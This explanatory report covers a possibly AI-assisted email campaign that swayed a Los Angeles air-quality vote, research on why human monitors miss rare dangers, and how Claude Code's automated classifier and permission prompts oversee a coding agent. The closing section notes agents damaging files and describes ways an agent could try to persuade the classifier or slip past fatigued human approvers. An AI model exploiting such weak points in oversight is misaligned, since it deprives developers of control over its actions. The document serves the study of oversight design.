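The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff write the rules, and a board of 13 elected and appointed members votes on them. Many members hold other public offices. In June 2025 the board considered Rules 1111 and 1121, which staff had spent nearly two years preparing. The rules would have set rising targets for sales of electric furnaces and water heaters and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas unit sold, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace.

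The district estimated that the rules would eventually cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, by six tons a day and prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The benefits would have been spread over millions of people, while the costs would have fallen first on manufacturers and gas companies, and then probably on households that bought gas appliances. In Wilson's terms this was mostly entrepreneurial politics, although some of the households that benefited would probably also have paid.

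More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote. An item on the board's agenda usually draws only a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules 7–5, a result two members could have reversed by changing sides, and sent them back to a committee.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that called itself the "first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times traced them through public records in an investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. In a sponsored trade-magazine article two months after the vote, he said that the platform had "made the ultimate difference" and that the district's staff were not used to tens of thousands of emails.

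The district's staff had doubts about the messages. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorized messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who discover a stranger's letter under their own name may be especially likely to complain, or may mistake the district's inquiry for a scam and delete it. The district reasonably said it could not draw a conclusion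 about the whole batch, though some of the messages were probably unauthorized.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If each email came from a different one of those people, about 4% of them responded. That rate is plausible for an organized appeal, so the volume of emails alone doesn't prove fraud.

### AI, money and the deciding votes

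Nobody has published evidence that settles whether AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI's role was uncertain, despite the headline on the reprinted article. CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions at first. Clevinger later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules, said he was highly skeptical of the denial.

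The campaign's funder is also unknown. Klink did not tell the newspaper who paid or how much. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, but its parent's link to Klink's firm does not prove that it paid for the emails.

Klink defended the campaign as ordinary outreach. He said that the district had done a poor job of informing residents about the costs, and that CiviClick helped them learn about the rules and write directly to board members. He also pointed out that the emails were only part of the opposition. Almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups, and a candidate for governor also opposed the rules.

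The board had other reasons for caution. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, warned it that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of rewiring their homes and the strain on the power grid.

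People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said the same, but he and CiviClick had a reason to exaggerate because they were selling a service. No board member is on record as changing sides because of the emails. With a margin of two members, it is quite possible that the emails tipped the vote, but just as possible that the threat of a federal lawsuit would have been enough. The emails may also have strengthened the local governments' letters by making them look like the view of ordinary residents.

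Advocates for the rules asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case after the board's March 2026 meeting. At that meeting, the air district's executive officer said the agency was considering a "more aggressive" way to check the emails.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending emails that opposed a rule on gas water heaters. Those emails had come through another platform, Speak4. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported in October that Chevron had funded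 the group behind the opposition. The group claimed victory after the region's regulators recommended delaying the rule.

The North Carolina commissioners discovered the problem by replying to emails, which an official can do with a few but not with 20,000. A local board is also more exposed than EPA, which has to answer arguments and can answer each one once, however many people repeat it. Elected officials reasonably want to know how many of their constituents care about an issue, and a full inbox looks like evidence that many do. The district's staff could have grouped the emails, but labeling them "20,000 letters from one campaign" would still have suggested that 20,000 residents were worried.

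A count of letters is informative because writing a letter takes some effort. If each letter takes half an hour to write, 20,000 letters are evidence that many people cared about the issue. But if a consultant can produce them for pennies, the count is mainly evidence that somebody had the money to pay for them. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that AI could reduce the effort to zero, and that officials would then no longer know what matters to the public.

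### Why individual wording defeats grouping

EPA's routine depends on recognizing duplicate comments, which software does by scoring how much their texts overlap. Suppose two comments have 20 words each, with no word repeated within a comment. If they differ in one word, they share 19 of 20, and their cosine similarity, a common measure of overlap, is 0.95, just enough to meet Pew's threshold. If they differ in two words, the score drops to 0.90 and the software treats them as separate comments. Pew's measure compared characters, but the principle is the same. A lower threshold would catch more rewording, but it would also start to group comments that are merely about the same subject.

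Software could reword form letters without modern AI. A letter with ten gaps and four choices of phrase for each gap has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, versions. On May 24, 2017, the FCC received 86,237 comments in one second, no two exactly alike. One praised a policy that had "functioned supremely well for decades", and another praised a system that had "functioned fabulously smoothly for decades". A reader who saw the two side by side would guess that a machine had swapped the adverbs.

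A language model can vary the order of the arguments, the tone and the personal details from message to message, and a sender can spread the messages over several weeks. Farrell and Schneier's *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, published the same month as the New York report, said that investigators had caught the FCC fakes because they were crude and warned that AI would make it possible to produce convincing ones in bulk.

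Individually worded emails can take 100 times as long to review as emails that software can sort into groups, even when the wording adds no new argument. If an official spends one minute on each of 20,000 emails, the job takes 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. If software can sort the same emails into 20 groups and the official spends ten minutes on each group, it takes a little over three hours.

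The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has begun to face this problem. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing office that works for Congress, examined how the IRS handles comments. Most tax rules attract very few. In a random sample of ten, four drew five comments or fewer. But a 2023 proposal on digital assets such as cryptocurrency drew 44,821, and one on a tax credit for hydrogen drew 29,989.

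Interest groups gave their members templates for commenting on the IRS's hydrogen rule, and software can match comments written from a template. Some commenters on digital assets said they had used AI, and others complained that the IRS was getting AI-written spam. IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point. The agency has no way to identify such comments. It has software for finding near-duplicates but had used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because loading the comments and setting up accounts takes time.

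These comments may well have come from real people. Someone who struggles to write formal English, or who has never read a tax regulation, may use AI to express an honest opinion, and the IRS must consider what the comment says. Officials said they had enough staff at the time and that the volume of comments did not substantially delay either rule. The IRS case is better evidence that AI can add to overseers' work than that it can keep them from doing it.

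The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* provides evidence against a general flood of AI comments. The institute ran 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, one on telephone networks and one on satellites, through a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, then had an AI model write up the results. The program classified 131 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed some trace of AI. In one of them, a Brazilian satellite company's filing, the opening sections looked human and the more routine later sections looked partly machine-written.

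These were specialist proceedings in which companies and trade groups made detailed arguments, so a campaign had little to gain from sending many comments. The institute acknowledged this and said that its detection program makes mistakes. Its test is good evidence that AI had not taken over routine comments in these two proceedings, but much weaker evidence about a fight over net neutrality or household heating.

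### Labels and samples

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, has recommended ways to handle mass comments. According to GAO's summary, agencies should consider using software to remove duplicates, posting one example of an identical comment, or reporting how many they received. They should also flag computer-generated comments. The first three measures are cheap and place almost no burden on genuine commenters, but they work best on form letters. The advice on computer-generated comments dates from 2021, before most people had access to AI writing tools.

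GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, disagreed, saying that its guidelines were deliberately flexible and reflected long experience with such comments. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments.

Congress has considered putting similar steps into law. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643), a 2026 House bill, would require agencies to check "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human being submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments. The version Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced would let an agency post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the rest.

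The sampling option may not survive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which committee chairman James Comer offered in July, keeps the human check and the labels but omits the option to post a sample. The House Oversight Committee voted 24–19 on July 22 to send an amended bill to the full House, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 reported that only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it. The subject seems to have become more partisan, since an earlier version reached the House floor in May 2024 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and is usually used for bills with broad support (Congressional Record, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024).

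The bill defines mass comments as an organized submission of "identical, or substantively identical" comments, which could include letters that AI has reworded. Agencies would still need a way to recognize them. A language model might do that by grouping comments by argument instead of wording. GAO used one to summarize public suggestions about which tax rules the IRS should write next. IRS lawyers said that before using AI to analyze comments on a proposed rule, they would have to decide whether that satisfies the law, since the agency must consider every unique comment. The concern is reasonable, because staff could miss an unusual but important objection if a model grouped it with common ones. Staff could reduce that risk by reading a sample from each group and every comment that fits no group.

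Labels also do little to help a board that counts letters. A board that wants to know what residents think would learn more from surveying a random sample of them, because nobody can change the result by sending 20,000 emails. Many respondents may still know little about a complicated technical question, as Pew noted about net neutrality.

### Checking that commenters are real

Stronger remedies are meant to establish who submitted a comment. The simplest requires the commenter to click a link in a confirmation email. When the South Coast district contacted 172 people, 167 did not reply, which left it unclear whether they had sent the emails in their names. Had the district required confirmation at submission, the same silence would have left those 167 emails uncounted. A link would also stop a firm from using a stranger's real address. It would not stop someone who creates thousands of temporary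 addresses, and Pew found that more than eight million FCC comments used such addresses.

Proof of personhood goes further by requiring each participant to show that they are a distinct human being, ideally without revealing which one. The South Coast district has considered a secure website for comments and mandatory human verification for every submission. In February 2026, Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a California bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. It would also make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public" under the state's open meetings and public records laws.

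Checking that a human submitted a comment would not solve the problem by itself. A human can submit AI-written text or use another person's name, and one 19-year-old sent the FCC 7.7 million comments. To stop that kind of flood, an agency has to know that each person is commenting only once, or at least only once under one name, which usually means collecting more information.

Genuine commenters bear much of the burden of identity checks. Some fear that their data will leak, and others have reasons not to give their names to the government or to an employer who might search the docket. The federal comment website currently accepts anonymous comments. Online commenting has opened the process to people who can't easily attend a meeting, such as shift workers, parents and people with disabilities. A complicated check could shut some of them out again. Plummer, who wants an investigation into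 the South Coast emails, worries that new safeguards will discourage ordinary people from taking part.

The theory of concentrated and diffuse interests suggests that this burden would be uneven. A five-minute identity check hardly matters to a trade association's lawyer, who comments as part of the job, but it may deter a resident with little at stake. The check can therefore remove some real members of the public along with the fake ones, while leaving the industry's own comments untouched.

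Lighter checks reduce this burden but are easier to defeat. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, suggests asking only for a ZIP code. That would discourage a careless outsider, but not the firms in the FCC case, which already had millions of names with matching addresses. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. This protects commenters from neighbors and employers, but they have to trust whoever holds the list. Even this check is probably more trouble than it is worth for a local rule that draws 20 comments. An agency could turn on a stricter check only when the volume rises far above normal.

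None of these checks would stop real people from using AI to comment constantly. *Planning Magazine* describes a British service that lets a person register an objection to something, such as housing projects, and then automatically sends it to every project under review. Proof of personhood would not remove any of these objections, because each comes from a real resident who holds that opinion. The planning office would still have to read them all, unless it had software to help or used fees or caps to limit how many each person could send.

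## Drug alerts and baggage screening: how human monitors lose attention

The Los Angeles air district received more emails than its staff could check. People also miss things when they have enough time, when nobody is trying to overwhelm them, and when watching is their whole job. Psychologists began studying these failures during the Second World War, and much of the later evidence comes from hospitals and airports.

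Oversight fatigue is the decline in an overseer's scrutiny as requests or alerts accumulate. Hospital staff usually call it alert fatigue. Tiredness is one cause, but even a well-rested monitor may miss a target because it is very rare, stop checking a machine because it is usually right, or dismiss a warning because most earlier ones were useless. Breaks help with tiredness but do little about these other causes.

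### Fewer detections after half an hour

British airmen searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more radar signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He built a simulated display called the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved around a dial in regular steps and the watcher had to report when it occasionally took a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments found that the decline usually ends within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

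Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate it with a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

People also detect signals more slowly and less accurately when harmless events come faster, even if the chance that any one event is a signal stays the same. A monitor who inspects 30 items a minute will therefore usually do worse than one who inspects five.

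Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. The watcher may become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or may become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of signals the watcher reports, F is the share of harmless events the watcher reports by mistake, and z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the watcher can tell signals from harmless events. The criterion, c, is how cautious the watcher is about reporting a signal.

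Suppose a watcher at first catches 90% of signals and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless events, and an hour later catches 69% and raises false alarms on 2%. The watcher can still tell signals from harmless events as well as before (sensitivity is about 2.55 both times), but now needs more evidence before raising an alarm (the criterion has risen from 0 to about 0.8).

Many early studies found only this growing caution, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. Critics replied that watchers in many modern experiments make almost no false alarms from the start, so extra caution can only lower the hit rate, and the formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that may not exist. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies dismissing every such loss. They also doubt that any single theory will explain the decrement.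 One plausible contributor is that people start out expecting more signals than they get, then adjust.

### Rare targets

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening from classic vigilance tasks by how long the signal lasts. A radar signal disappears if the watcher looks away, whereas an X-ray of a suitcase or a breast stays on the screen until the screener moves on. Screeners still miss many targets, and they do so from the start of a session if the targets are rare enough.

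Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. Fifty cancers is a small sample, but harder images can't explain the gap because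 the cases were the same in both settings.

The effect may be much stronger for extremely rare items. Players of a baggage-search game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A screener who does well on common threats may therefore still do badly on very rare ones.

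People seem to miss rare targets mostly because they become more cautious about reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, they found a large shift in the criterion (how much evidence people need before reporting a target) but no reliable change in sensitivity (how well people distinguish targets from non-targets). The size of the shift is less certain than its direction because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results.

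Some misses come from haste. People who rarely find anything learn to answer "nothing here" quickly, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that many of these errors go away if searchers can take back an answer. An undo button is easy to add, but it only helps if the searcher notices the mistake before the suitcase is on the plane.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

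Automation complacency means checking an automated system so little that one misses its failures or notices them late. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on what the person believes about the machine. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure, as *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes, and on most days this does no harm.

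In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about four-fifths of these when the system's reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, but only about a third when it stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges were good at catching the faults in both cases.

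Competing demands on attention therefore matter as much as trust. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that people become complacent when other tasks compete with monitoring, that this affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not overcome it. A developer who approves an AI agent's actions between other tasks is in much the same position as the volunteers who also had to fly the plane.

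Making automation less reliable is not much of a solution. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise more reliable automation, and found no such link. This suggests that complacency is not just mind wandering, though with only 16 participants the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

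### When doctors override drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software creates a different problem by interrupting people with warnings that are often not worth reading. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. If it finds a listed conflict, such as two drugs that are dangerous together, it displays an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, usually after choosing a reason from a menu.

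Doctors override most of these alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 drug interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reason was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended.

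Such high override rates are poor evidence of how carefully doctors read the alerts. Suppose software issues 1,100 alerts, and 100 of them call for a different prescription. A careful doctor who accepts exactly those 100 overrides 91% of the alerts. A careless doctor who accepts 100 at random has the same override rate but catches only about nine of the alerts that matter. Someone has to examine the patients' records to tell the two doctors apart.

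*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts over three years. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides, or 68.2%, to be appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers including sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. Because the researchers picked the heaviest overriders, the typical prescriber there may have done better.

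Other evidence suggests that most overrides are reasonable. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified any further action before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors were already dealing with the others, or they did not matter for that patient. But in the cases that did justify action, the doctor had not acted, and the researchers did not know why.

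Judgments of which overrides are appropriate vary too much to give one general rate. Two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed covered intensive care units in overlapping months of 2016. Reviewers in one judged none of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, while reviewers in the other judged 82% appropriate. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed closely, so much of the difference probably comes from each study's criteria and choice of alerts. For example, one panel may accept an override if the doctor wrote "will monitor", while another may require proof that the doctor did so.

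Inappropriate overrides can still do serious harm. Only five of the 23 studies looked for drug injuries, and the review lists an increase from inappropriate overrides in all five. The evidence suggests that doctors are usually right to dismiss an alert, but that the habit also makes them dismiss some they should heed.

### Ranking alerts and removing them

If doctors learn from useless alerts to ignore useful ones, making the useful ones look different should help. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One center displayed alerts differently by severity, while the other displayed them all alike. They examined 71,350 alerts from a year of hospital care.

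| | Ranked by severity | Not ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate partly reflects the ranked site's use of hard stops, which prevent doctors from simply clicking past the most severe alerts. The figures for moderately severe alerts are better evidence that ranking changes what doctors choose to do. But they come from two hospitals with different ordering systems, and the researchers did not assign ranking at random, so differences in staff or software may account for some of the gap. The most worrying figure is the 34% acceptance rate at the site where all alerts looked alike, which means doctors there overrode about two-thirds of the most severe alerts.

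Hard stops also cause problems when the software is wrong, since the doctor may have information about the patient that the software lacks. A milder measure is to make overriding slower. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where doctors had to enter a password to override an alert. The extra effort may make a doctor think again, but if a password is required for every trivial alert, typing it will become a habit too.

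Someone also has to decide which alerts are severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels to use or what to call them. The companies that supply the lists usually know nothing about the individual patient, so they have to rate each pair of drugs for a generic patient, even though a combination that is dangerous for someone with a heart condition may be routine for someone else.

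Hospitals can also remove a whole class of alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after an urban medical center did so. It measured the number of alerts and how often doctors accepted them. These are sensible measures of workload, but they can't show whether patients were safer, because they leave out drug interactions that no longer trigger an alert.

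A hospital may be able to correct one rule instead of removing a whole class of alerts. At the teaching hospital with the 38,409 "very severe" alerts, one combination of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of them. The software checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and ignored patient details such as heart measurements. Correcting the rule for that combination could remove up to half of the interruptions and leave every other warning in place.

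### Fake guns in real luggage

Hospital software warns too often, whereas an airport baggage screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and explosives into the images of passengers' bags. The screener does not know in advance which bags contain a fictional threat. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the screener found it.

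The inserted threats make targets more common, give screeners feedback they almost never get from real work, and make it possible to measure each screener's performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate at many airports must take further training and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the inserted threats on average.

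That score is useful only if finding a fictional gun is about as hard as finding a real one. The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 inserted threats, and the screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Such problems were far more common when the system placed threats among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons, and their scores would then overstate how safe the airport was.

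*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 95% miss rate, the worst on record for baggage screeners. This can't be compared directly with the 88% hit rate, because the two figures come from different places and kinds of test, but it is a reason not to treat a good score on planted images as proof of good screening.

Laboratory experiments support planting targets, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter among similar shapes and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, each followed by feedback. In an experiment with 32 students, the hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at shapes that resembled the planted targets, but did not inspect more of each image before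 giving up.

When students searched for both Ts and Os, but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Planted guns may therefore do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar explosive. Airports would have to vary the planted threats and keep adding new ones, and even then the tests would only cover threats that somebody had thought of.

Feedback can help or hurt, depending on how often it leads people to expect a target. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial worsens the low-prevalence effect, presumably because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted targets makes targets seem fairly common. Becker and colleagues concluded that the students improved because targets seemed more common to them, not because of the feedback alone.

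More hits may come with more false alarms, and at an airport each false alarm means another bag to search by hand. False alarms increased in an earlier experiment that inserted bursts of frequent targets, but they stayed rare in the 2026 experiments. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

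In 2016 GAO reported that some American airports had not sent complete results from these tests of screeners' attention to the national database of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs passenger screening in the United States. Results were missing because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. This limited the agency's ability to improve training, and it later fixed the problem on GAO's recommendation.

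### Choosing a remedy

An employer can often tell from its records which problem it has. If misses increase through a shift and fall after a break, shorter watches and more breaks are the obvious remedy. If people miss planted targets in their first ten minutes, rest is unlikely to help much, and more frequent and varied tests are more likely to help. If reviewers find that most dismissed warnings deserved dismissal, the employer should fix the warnings before blaming the staff.

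Complacency is harder to reduce. The 1993 experiment suggests that giving monitors fewer other tasks would help, but this is expensive because employers often buy automation so that one person can do several jobs. Planted failures might also keep people checking, because they would make the machine look less dependable than it is. This is a reasonable inference from the baggage screening evidence, but the experiments with letters and X-rays did not test it.

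Removing useless alerts can raise the share of real dangers among those that remain. In the example of 1,100 alerts, about 9% (100) deserve action. If the hospital correctly removes 900 of the useless ones, half of the remaining 200 deserve action, and a doctor has good reason to read each one. This is much harder when only one event in 10,000 is dangerous. To reach the same proportion, a filter would have to discard 9,998 of the 9,999 harmless events without losing the dangerous one. People would then have to trust the filter, and they tend to stop checking machines that are nearly always right.

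## Permission prompts in Claude Code: human approval against automated review

Software developers already have to choose between checking a machine's work themselves and leaving the checking to an automated reviewer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files, run commands and use the internet from a developer's computer. Nearly everything it does is harmless, but one wrong command can wipe a database or publish a password. Its main safeguard used to be the permission prompt, a request for a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automated reviewer as the default for individual and team subscribers. The company had compared the two and found that people caught about one in seven dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer caught nearly nine in ten.

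### What the developer sees

Anthropic's documentation includes an example prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and four choices. The developer can approve the command, approve it and stop prompts for similar ones, approve it and leave later decisions to the automated reviewer, or refuse.

Claude Code normally runs read-only commands, such as listing files or searching text, without asking for permission. If the developer chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same project, so one approval can replace hundreds of later prompts.

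A developer who reads every prompt can still approve something harmful, because the prompt shows the command, not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports involved both). The command `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

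The same command can also be safe in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers type to delete the results of an earlier build and rebuild. What it deletes depends on the project's own tools, which the prompt does not show.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its automated reviewer auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit project files without review, because a developer can usually undo those edits. A separate AI model, the classifier, checks most other actions before they run.

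The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks each action, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through that action before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%, reducing needless interruptions from about 850 to about 40.

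The classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If an agent asks to cancel a job on a shared computer, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it.

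When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions start new terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes that default.

### One dangerous command in each session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

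| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. (Anthropic gave the totals and the figures of 800 and 6; the other two follow by subtraction.)

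People refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they are little evidence that a person who clicks through prompts will catch what the classifier misses.

The study measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a useless reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain auto mode's score, because its rate of false alarms on staff traffic was low. However, Anthropic has changed the classifier since it measured that rate.

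### Why rest would not repair the check

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, the form that oversight fatigue takes when the task is to approve actions. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

But even the fresh testers approved most of the commands. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the fresh ones, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and approved the other 874. Breaks and shorter sessions would recover some of those 36 extra catches but would not prevent the 874 approvals.

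The decline may be partly due to causes other than tiredness. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the 51st to be harmless, much as baggage screeners come to expect harmless bags. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic did not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

It is also unclear why fresh testers approved so many dangerous commands. They may not have read them, may have read them without understanding them, or may have assumed that a commercial product would not propose anything terrible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents. The reason for the approvals affects the remedy, since a clearer prompt helps only people who read it. The commands were clearly dangerous, so failure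 to read them seems the most likely explanation for many of the approvals.

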